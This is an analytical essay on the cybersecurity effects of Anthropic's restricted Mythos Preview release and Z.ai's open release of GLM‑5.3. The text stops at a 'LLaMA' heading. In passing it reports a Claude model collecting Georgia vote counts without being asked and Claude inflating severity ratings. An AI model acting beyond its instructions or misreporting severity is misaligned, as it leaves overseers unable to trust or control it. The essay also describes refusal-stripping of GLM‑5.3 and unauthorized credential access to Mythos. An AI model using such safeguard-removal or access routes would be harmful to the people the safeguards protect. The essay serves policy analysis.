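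Anthropic chose its partners for their reach, not at random, and these large firms have security teams that can act on what a model finds. They might have pulled ahead in 2026 even without access. A difference that had been building for years is unlikely, because the two groups show no clear divergence in the months before access and a placebo test with a pretend launch in April 2025 showed no effect. It is harder to rule out a sudden difference in spring 2026 that had some other cause. The result applies to firms like these, and a small company with two programmers might gain much less.

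### Chinese disclosure rules

Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and it forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists. The comparison uses only changes over time, so a constant rule does not distort it. If China tightened the rule after April 2026, however, Chinese disclosures would fall and Glasswing's growth would look larger than it was.

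Mosk looked for signs of a clampdown. Researchers outside China can publish a flaw in a Chinese product through an independent issuer of CVE numbers without the vendor's consent, so a clampdown should have pushed disclosures into that channel. But the independent share barely changed, from 63% before to 61% after. Chinese vendors' own publications rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the number of independent researchers credited on a flaw in a Chinese product rose from 50 to 57.

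VulDB, the main independent issuer for Chinese products, gave out 172 numbers for them in April but only 18 in July, before the count recovered in August. Mosk treats the dip as unrelated to Chinese policy, but it may have slightly inflated the estimates for early summer. Public data cannot reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

### What companies find and what they publish

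The number of flaws a company discloses is a poor measure of how many it finds. Cloudflare published no CVEs in April and May, when it found its 2,000 bugs, and only about one a month afterwards. A company that runs software on its own servers can fix it there and has no users to warn. JPMorganChase, one of the thirteen firms, had no published flaws in the whole period.

Anthropic gave a much larger figure in October. According to The Hacker News, partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic verified another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey of only some Glasswing members, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. By comparison, Mosk's thirteen firms published about 9,000 flaws from all sources in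 the six months after the launch.

Mosk therefore calls the estimate a lower bound on what the model helped firms discover, which is probably right. Firms have quietly repaired some of the flaws it misses, but they know about others and have not repaired them yet. Neither the CVE catalogue nor Anthropic's survey separates the two groups.

### Repair times

Mosk measured repair at two stages. The first was how quickly vendors fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on outside researchers' findings, records when it reported each flaw, and publishes an advisory after the fix. Glasswing firms did not handle these reports more slowly than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The second stage was how quickly teams that maintain versions of Linux, such as Debian and Red Hat, pass vendors' fixes on to users. These teams had no access to the model,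 yet their median time to ship a fix for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software remained one day.

Before access, a Glasswing firm took about 109 days to resolve a typical report from the Zero Day Initiative, and firms fixed only 28% within 90 days. At that pace, a vendor that learned of a flaw on 7 April would fix it in late July, a few weeks before Z.ai released GLM‑5.3. Access gave these firms many more flaws to work on, so they repaired more in total, but it did not measurably change the repair rate μ in the head-start formula.

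These measures also leave out the slowest repairs, since they cover only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed. Mosk acknowledges this and notes that partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, while the thirteen firms' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month. A backlog of unfixed flaws could therefore have been growing without appearing in these measures.

### Researchers and firms left outside

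Large vendors have long relied on outsiders to find flaws in their products, often for a reward called a bug bounty. After Glasswing launched, those outsiders were competing with internal teams that had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 external people and teams credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers whose 2024 finds were all in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than comparable researchers without that history, but about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. They were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

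For a specialist in Glasswing firms' code, the 57% decline amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years, because even specialists receive few credits. Outsiders sent the thirteen firms about three times as many successful reports as before, and most of the increase came from people with no credit in 2024. Experienced specialists therefore declined relative to newcomers and others who had not worked on that code, but outside interest in it did not collapse. Part of the decline may also have begun earlier, since the specialists' lead in this code was already shrinking during 2025.

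Still, the move matters for judging restricted access. Some of the attention that Anthropic's partners no longer needed went to the firms it left out, and this displacement helps defenders. More finds appeared in Chinese firms' code, although few researchers account for them.

Relative to Chinese firms, firms with access to the model through Project Glasswing roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they uncovered. Mosk compares this selective access to an export control set by a private firm. The study shows that Glasswing firms removed flaws faster, but not that Chinese products became less secure than before. Even so, an attacker choosing between two similar routers would have reason to target the one whose maker had searched for flaws with weaker tools.

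### What attackers did

Within a month of publication, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the flaws that Glasswing firms published before the launch. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms. In Mosk's breakdown, most of the fall was in zero-days, which attackers were using before anyone published the flaw, rather than in later attacks that might have drawn on the published details.

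| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws | Change against Chinese firms | Change against 26 other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | −0.92 points, from 1.42% | −0.61 points, from 1.64% (could be chance) |
| Exploited within three months | −0.78 points, from 1.73% (could be chance) | −1.24 points, from 1.89% |
| Exploited before publication | −0.85 points, from 1.20% | −0.87 points, from 1.42% |

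The one-month and three-month results reverse order depending on the comparison group, which is a reason for caution. Attacks on Chinese products also come to light a median of 175 days after publication, so the short windows included only eight exploited flaws in Chinese products. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. From January 2024 to March 2026, the Glasswing firms published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.9%) within three months. If the firms publish two-thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1%, a fall of about 40% that comes entirely from the larger denominator. The additional flaws also lower the zero-day share almost automatically, because a company that finds a flaw by scanning its code did not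 learn of it from an attack.

The number of exploited flaws is the better measure, and it did not change detectably. The three-month estimate is a fall of about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% fewer to 38% more. Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. Based on the study's standard errors, this holds for the two- and three-month windows, but the upper limit is about 2.6 times as many for the one-month window and about 2.9 times as many for attacks that began after publication.

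So the study offers no evidence that defenders pre-empted attacks. It may be too early to tell, since criminals had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before April, and the firms see only about four a month. It is mildly reassuring that attackers did not visibly use more of the Glasswing flaws, since publishing so many could have helped them. The number of these flaws with public exploit code did rise by about 65%, roughly in line with disclosures, and the flaws scored as high as before on a standard system for predicting exploitation.

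Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, the reassurance depends on how much work an exploit takes. In Ament and colleagues' Firefox tests, an open model built working exploits from published fixes for about $1,000 each, which suggests that this limit was already weakening by the autumn.

### Open-source repairs

Mosk's firms employ people to repair their software, but much open-source software depends on volunteers, and its patching record looks far worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows for a fix, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked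 the company to slow down.

The same update says that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because only quick repairs could have been finished by the time of the update.

Finding flaws took far less human effort than checking them. By May, the model had produced 23,019 candidates, each possibly a real flaw, a harmless bug or a mistake. Before a maintainer saw a candidate, outside security firms reproduced the problem, judged its severity and wrote a report. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* presents Anthropic's numbers as a flow diagram from 23,019 candidates to 88 public advisories, with a conspicuous amount of human work in between.

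By 2 November the number of candidates had grown to 37,966. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) lists what had happened to them:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
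| Patched in the original project | 629 |

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published a much lower figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts 217 fixes against the 37,966 candidates and calls the result "a staggering failure". Both this figure and the higher one, 629, come from Anthropic. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that 629 is the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, while 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list. The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic reveals details in it only after a flaw's disclosure window closes.

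The ledger and the dashboard differ on the trend as well as the total. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November and concluded that repair had nearly stopped. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, so maintainers had released about 208 fixes over roughly the same period. Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck analyses, had noticed the mismatch in September and took it as a sign of careless record-keeping.

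Dividing fixes by candidates is also unfair to the maintainers, who cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. They had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, close to the 14% for serious flaws in May. The ledger nearly tripled in length between early September and early November, so many of the reports were recent.

An older group of reports gives a fairer test. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches in November belonged to that group, 61% of it was still open more than five months later, which implies a half-life of at least seven and a half months. With that half-life, a six-month head start leaves about 57% of the flaws open. Some of the reports were surely false alarms that needed no fix, and Anthropic misses some patches, so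 real repair was probably somewhat faster. Even so, repair was too slow for a head start of a few months to protect most of this software.

These numbers are consistent with the 129,000 flaws that partners verified. That figure is for discoveries, mostly outside Anthropic's open-source ledger, and a company can verify a flaw long before fixing it. The ledger also excludes partners' repairs to their own products. Companies can move faster on their own code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for businesses, customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, nearly ten times VulnCheck's count for seven months of open-source work.

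### The maintainers' burden

Anthropic first tried to protect maintainers by having experts check each finding, which kept the quality up but held back thousands of candidates. On 8 October it opened a free scanner for projects that ask for it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had by then also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. These changes moved the checking from paid experts to the maintainers.

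Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows the problems this can cause. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that the project had published by November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. According to Cornelißen, curl was receiving so many reports from all sources that since 26 October it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public. Attackers can read these reports as soon as the developers can. The project presumably accepts this risk for minor flaws, but Mythos Preview took over a Linux machine by combining flaws that were minor on their own.

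VulnCheck sees the curl results as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real, but the two figures measure different things. The 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of all candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the rate also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The rate can therefore be high among reviewed findings and low among unreviewed reports to a particular project, especially one as thoroughly searched as curl.

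Claude's severity ratings are a clearer weakness. Garrity found that, among flaws with ratings from both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings make it harder for overworked maintainers to decide which reports to read first.

In August, Anthropic also announced a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. The credits pay for using Claude, which could help maintainers check reports and draft patches faster, but they do not pay a volunteer to judge whether a patch will break other people's software, and that judgment may be the scarcer resource.

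Writing patches is not always the slow part. The software company Chainguard, which later joined Glasswing, runs its own AI search of open-source code, called Athena. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the company says it had more than 40,000 findings and over 2,000 patches but held back disclosure because nobody had tried to disclose responsibly on that scale. Its first batch of fifty includes flaws that developers had already fixed in the latest version, in some cases years ago, without issuing an advisory. Many organisations still run the old versions. Chainguard sells secure software and benefits from alarm about this, but the problem is real and is missing from every count above, since a flaw recorded as "patched" by Anthropic can still be open on most of the machines that have it.

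### Schneier's criticism

The best-known early critic was the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (8 June 2026), he wrote that Mythos Preview was finding many flaws but "almost none of them has been patched". He found something "fishy" in the data, objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and denied that the model was better than others at finding vulnerabilities.

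Anthropic seems not to have answered Schneier directly, and it did not respond to Poireault's request for comment on VulnCheck's figures in November. Its May update had already given the three reasons for the low number of patches. Later figures support Schneier's point that open-source repair is slow. They do not support "almost none" as a description of the whole programme, because they never included partners' own repairs.

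Anthropic has a reasonable defence for its secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. For each finding in the ledger, it publishes a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the full report but that does not reveal the report. When the details come out, readers can use the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed them. But they cannot use it to tell whether a flaw is real or serious, and the survey behind the 129,000 figure has no comparable check.

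Schneier's claim about other models is harder to judge because Epoch AI knew of no public test that could settle it. Mosk's comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms suggests that Mythos Preview added some capability beyond that of public models, though perhaps less than Anthropic implied in its publicity. One of Schneier's readers fairly objected that, without the unreleased data, nobody could flatly say the model was no better.

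VulnCheck reports that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That is about 0.5%, compared with about 1% for flaws in general, but the numbers are too small to establish a difference. The rate would also be low if the programme had succeeded and maintainers had fixed these flaws before attackers learned of them.

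### Comparison with a broad release

Mosk's study compares having Mythos Preview with not having it, but the case for a head start depends on having it before attackers do. Every firm in the study faced attackers who lacked the model. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, the Glasswing firms' security teams might have found just as many flaws, but their attackers would have been stronger.

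More data of the same kind would not close this gap. A general release would give the model to attackers of every firm's products at once, and δₜ, the term for each month, absorbs whatever affects all firms equally. The difference between the groups could therefore stay at zero even if attacks doubled everywhere. The method could also overstate the benefit if attackers switch targets. If Glasswing firms' products became harder to attack and criminals moved to Chinese routers, attacks would fall in one group and rise in the other, and the estimate would show a large benefit even though the total number of attacks had not changed.

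A broad release would also have given the model to the outside researchers, Chinese firms and the maintainers of small projects. Outside researchers tripled their reports to Glasswing firms even without the model, so with it they might have found many more flaws, whether to report or to exploit. Vendors typically take 109 days to fix a flaw, and they would have had to fix these while under attack. Volunteer projects would have taken longer. Mosk's results make it plausible that defenders with good security teams used the months of restricted access well. How many attacks those months prevented depends on what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April, which no firm in the data experienced.

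## What followed when similar models became freely available

Anthropic never published the weights of Mythos Preview, so nobody can observe what attackers would have done with them in April 2026. The closest evidence is what happened after Z.ai published the weights of GLM‑5.3, which was nearly as capable, in late August. Two older cases show how much the outcome of such a sequence can vary.

### GPT‑2 and DALL‑E 2

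OpenAI announced GPT‑2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. Two graduate students at Brown University published a replication in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse by then, although outside researchers had trained GPT‑2 to imitate extremist propaganda. Misuse seems to have stayed rare afterwards, so the delay probably prevented very little.

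OpenAI opened its image generator DALL‑E 2 to a small group in April 2022 and blocked sexual and violent images. On 22 August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a rival whose safety filter users could switch off by editing the code. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child sexual abuse from a single dark-web forum. OpenAI's limits had kept such images off its own product, but offenders favoured open models that they could run on their own computers.

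The open substitute arrived about four and a half months after DALL‑E 2, almost the same gap as between Mythos Preview and GLM‑5.3. The charity's count came more than a year later.

### GLM‑5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM‑5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got the model first, in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that verified users could apply to use the model's most sensitive functions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. The company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights afterwards.

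Under the head-start formula, a two-week head start leaves about 90% of flaws open if the half-life is three months and 97% if it is twelve. Anthropic's partners had nearly five months from 7 April. That leaves 34% open with a three-month half-life, or about 65% with the half-life of seven and a half months that Anthropic's early open-source reports implied.

*GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language article from Donweb, summarises Anthropic's finding that several developers published versions of the model with the refusals removed within days of its release. Anthropic's own team removed the refusals on its first attempt, using about $4,400 of computing. On one standard test, the share of harmful requests the model refused fell from more than 90% to about 3%.

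Defenders also benefited. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for free and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. According to Axios, the AI platform Hugging Face had used the earlier GLM‑5.2 to investigate a breach after leading American models declined to help.

### Attacks before the weights came out

Attacks were already increasing before anyone could download GLM‑5.3, so a later increase would not by itself show that the model contributed. Three organisations publish counts of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps an official catalogue, and the security company Forescout has tracked the catalogue's growth. VulnCheck keeps a broader list, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses it. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026)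 gives Google's own figures, and *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the main ones.

| Count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws a month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | January to June | 24 | 11% on the first half of 2025 |
| VulnCheck | January to June | 83 | 10% on the second half of 2025 |
| Google, all exploited flaws | January to August | 18 | 71% on the 2025 average |
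| Google, zero-days only | January to August | 11 | 38% on the 2025 average |

The totals differ because each organisation decides for itself what counts. A third of VulnCheck's entries are flaws in content management systems, the software behind many websites. VulnCheck also saw attackers use 61 of the flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those. The large difference in growth is harder to explain, though Google covers a longer period and compares it with the whole of 2025.

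The rise in zero-days, which Woollacott calls marginal, looks larger next to earlier years. TechInformed reports that Google counted 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and that the annual total had stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. At eleven a month, the 2026 total reaches 88 by the end of August, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

Disclosures grew much faster than attacks. VulnCheck's count of published flaws rose 45% in half a year, and Google's monthly count more than doubled between January and August, to 10,740. But attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in the two previous years. This fits Mosk's suggestion that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws.

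Garrity found that half of the newly exploited flaws had been public for 80 days or less, down from 120 in 2025. This seems to show attackers getting faster, though part of the drop may be due to the surge in disclosures, since having more new flaws tends to lower the average age of those exploited.

Garrity also traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. He concluded that the danger was real but had been overhyped so far. However, the comparison covers only disclosed flaws, and criminals who find a flaw with AI have no reason to tell anyone which tool they used.

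*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. The counts are consistent with a modest increase, but VulnCheck's and CISA's end in June and Google's end within days of the GLM‑5.3 release, so they are useful mainly as a baseline for judging the later effects of an open model.

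### Black October

In late October 2026, security experts began calling the month "Black October". The name covers newly disclosed flaws, attacks, and accidents in which AI models acted without permission. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) describes one of the accidents, in which a Claude model collected vote counts from a public website of the state of Georgia without being asked. No attacker caused these accidents, so they are not evidence about misuse.

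The most serious disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. They had gone unnoticed for about a decade until researchers found them with the help of AI models.

PHP's security team released emergency fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October, four days earlier, and that mass attempts followed soon after the fixes. If the early attempts were genuine attacks, someone had either found the flaws independently or heard about them before the public did.

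Operators around the world took websites offline on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this was a precaution and that the downtime does not show that anyone had hacked the sites. CISA had seen no exploitation at that point.

The first confirmed successful attack came days later. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity caught an attacker running code on one of its honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract attacks. On 26 October CISA added the flaws to its catalogue and gave federal agencies three days to fix them. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called the evidence "by far the highest quality confirmation" of the attacks.

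The damage that followed was real but limited. According to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026), hackers with links to China exploited the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. SC Media UK's headline at the time was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking whether the month had been a real emergency or an overreaction. A third possibility is that the emergency response prevented a much larger wave of attacks.

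PHP2Shell is evidence both for and against the value of the head start. Defenders found the flaws and published a fix before anyone confirmed a successful attack. But the flaws were in some of the most widely used software in the world, and they had remained there through more than six months of Project Glasswing. For the last seven weeks of that time, anyone could have used GLM‑5.3 to search for them.

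### Which models the attackers used

Few of the year's attacks have a public link to AI, and the evidence for most of those links does not identify a model.

| Incident | Role of AI | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned mass attack by criminals | Google believes that AI helped develop the zero-day exploit | Google's intervention may have stopped it |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August | The security company Dream found that the attackers used open-source AI agents | Automated attack |
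| Attack from late September to early October | A hacker used ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration testing | A major incident |
| PHP2Shell attacks | Researchers found the flaws with AI; attackers' use of it not established | 24 compromised firewalls and one breach linked to the US government |
| Suspected theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Not established | Possibly billions of dollars |

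The Google Threat Intelligence Group said the planned mass attack was the first time it had seen an attacker use a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* quotes a Fortune report that Google did not think the criminals had used its Gemini model. They could therefore have used an open model or another company's closed one.

It is just as unclear whether the attacks involving Taiwan and ARTEX used open-weight models. An AI agent is a program built around a language model, and its code may be open while the model is closed. The "open-source AI agents" therefore did not necessarily run on open weights. Z.ai had not yet released GLM‑5.3's weights when Dream reported the attack on Taiwan.

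Anthropic's own threat reports name Claude as the model used. In 2025 the company described a criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, and a Chinese state-backed group that used it against about thirty targets. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using OpenAI's models for research, translation and simple programming. According to Donweb's article, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued from cases like these in early October 2026 that most known attacks have been publicly attributed to closed models, not open ones.

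The lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM‑5.3 is weak evidence that attackers weren't using it. The public record would probably look the same whichever models attackers preferred. Anthropic and OpenAI can examine how people use their models, but nobody has a comparable view of a model running on a criminal's own computer. Investigators who find malicious code on a hacked server can also rarely tell which model wrote it.

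### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and has long defended open models. He took the danger from Mythos Preview more seriously than earlier scares, and called the case "more nuanced" in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. By 6 October, he thought GLM‑5.3 had reached the level that people feared in April. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks in that case, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break.

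Black October began to make headlines about two weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" understated the expensive and turbulent adjustment that software companies faced. He still thought that prominent people had exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Lambert was less critical of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted "chaos", because companies running large online services were having a chaotic time.

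He also argued that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. An attacker with the Firefox exploit that Ament and colleagues built using GLM‑5.3 would still have to get people to visit a malicious page. Criminals already know how to do this. A column in Lawfare describes SocGholish, a criminal network that used hacked WordPress sites to offer visitors malware disguised as software updates. Such a group could add a browser exploit to pages that people already visit. But SocGholish did well without one, which supports Lambert's broader point that a lack of better exploits may not be what limits most criminals.

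The best reply to Lambert is that a quiet September does not show that defenders' long head start was unnecessary. By the end of August, Anthropic's partners had been repairing software for nearly five months, which Fasano and colleagues present as the purpose of the restricted release. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had yet checked with such a tool. It would also have been the most capable hacking model in existence, whereas in September ordinary defenders could use closed models that were ahead of GLM‑5.3.

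Releasing Mythos openly would also have helped the defenders that Anthropic left out. But Landolt and colleagues simulated giving both sides the better model, and their results suggest that attackers would have benefited more.

The reply is weaker if the head start achieved little. If about 65% of the flaws in open-source software were still unfixed in late August, attackers with GLM‑5.3 had plenty of targets and apparently made little use of them. That would suggest they were short of something other than exploits, such as time, skilled people or ways of turning a break-in into money. The answer could differ for commercial software, since firms in Project Glasswing had more capacity to fix flaws.

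Saxe argues that GLM‑5.2 was already the real emergency, which is a reason to distrust the whole comparison. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers were worried about that model in June because it cost about half as much to run as its closed rivals. If Saxe is right, open models could have raised crime gradually from early summer, with no visible jump when GLM‑5.3 came out.

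Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* draws a policy conclusion that does not depend on who is right about April. It argues that society can take a wait-and-see approach to criminal hacking with open models, though not to a takeover by superintelligent AI, because people already get hacked every day and the damage would be visible. This works only if the damage from a single model stays bearable. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are released, so what society learns from the damage can only help with the next model.

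### How much a quiet September can show

Google's counts allow a rough estimate of how much anyone could have learned by early October. Suppose that attackers normally use 18 flaws a month, that such events are independent, and that September's count was also 18. If the true rate had instead risen to *r*, the evidence would favour "no change" by a factor of

e^(*r* − 18) · (18/*r*)^18.

For an immediate 50% rise to 27 a month, the factor is about 5.5, which is fairly good evidence against a sudden jump. But attackers need time to learn a new tool. If only a quarter of the rise had arrived by September, the rate would have been about 20 and the factor is 1.14, which is almost no evidence. Distinguishing a permanent rate of 20 from one of 18 with odds of twenty to one would take nearly two years of data, and the actual problem is harder because the rate was already rising before the release.

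Reporting also takes time. If the 80-day median from publication to known exploitation still held, half of the eventually exploited flaws published on the day of GLM‑5.3's release would not be known to be exploited until after mid-November. Lambert's first verdict, less than six weeks after the release, counted against the most dramatic predictions but came too early to distinguish a small effect from a slow one.

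There are at least three explanations for the calm, and researchers could separate them with data that they could realistically collect.

| Evidence | Defenders had repaired the flaws | Few attackers need such a model | Attackers were still learning to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM‑5.3's success against April and September versions of the same programs | Much lower on the September versions | No clear prediction | Similar on both |
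| Exploited flaws after August, in partners' software and in other software | Rise mainly in other software | Little change in either | Later rise in both |
| Attackers' tools that investigators recover | AI-built exploits that often fail | Mostly older methods | A growing share built with AI |

Ament and colleagues have supplied part of the first test. GLM‑5.3 succeeded against every Firefox version they tried, which is evidence that the first explanation is incomplete, since Firefox had been checked extensively with AI help. But the model used clues from newly published fixes, and nobody has reported matching runs on Firefox versions from April. At about $1,000 a run, testing ten such programs in both versions would cost around $20,000 in computing, and setting up the attacks would cost much more. The second test needs exploitation counts through at least early 2027, and would have to allow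 for attackers who switch from well-repaired products to neglected ones.

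## Cases in which restricted access leaked

Z.ai chose to publish GLM‑5.3, but restricted models and tools also get out against their owners' wishes. The risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each of *n* organisations leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in its first two months, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The 1% figure is not especially pessimistic, since an organisation with 100 users reaches it if each user has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a leak.

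Organisations differ in how likely they are to leak, so who has access can matter more than how many do. Suppose that 45 of the 50 each have a 0.2% chance of leaking and the other five, which are careless, each have an 8.2% chance, which keeps the average at 1%. The chance of at least one leak is still about 40%, but excluding the five careless organisations cuts it to 9%. If all 50 carried the same risk, excluding any five would cut it only to 36%.

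Leaks at different organisations are also correlated, because the organisations share contractors, software and staff who change jobs. In the extreme case where either all 50 leak or none do, the chance of any leak is 1% instead of 39%. But a careless contractor who works for all 50 also makes each of them less secure, so connections like these may well raise the total risk.

A list of partners can also omit people who have access, such as contractors who test a model for its developer. The first known breach of Mythos Preview came through such a contractor.

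### Mythos Preview

A handful of outsiders began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private online forum that collects information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group located the model using that member's credentials and information from another company's data breach.

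The outsiders could send requests to the model but never held its weights. They reportedly did little with it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions building simple websites, and SiliconANGLE adds that they avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. If so, fear of detection restrained them, although monitoring had apparently not caught them. But this account depends on an anonymous source, and anyone close to the group had a reason to play down what it did.

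The access lasted between two and three weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access. Anthropic had revoked it by 28 April, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre. According to the bulletin, there were three intruders.

Anthropic found no sign that the unauthorized users had got beyond the contractor's systems, though Bloomberg's source said they could also use other unreleased models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the breach as a failure of the vendor's security at least as much as of Anthropic's control over the model. That is fair, but developers choose their vendors. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said each new partner would have to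 meet its security requirements before getting access. The April breach suggests that contractors need to meet requirements at least as strict.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that if members of a random online forum could get in, China already had. Nobody has published evidence of Chinese access, but these intruders became known because someone told a journalist, and a spy agency would have kept quiet.

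Three people using their access to build websites for a few weeks hardly shortened the defenders' head start. A criminal group with the same access might have built a collection of exploits in that time and kept them after Anthropic closed the accounts.

### LLaMA

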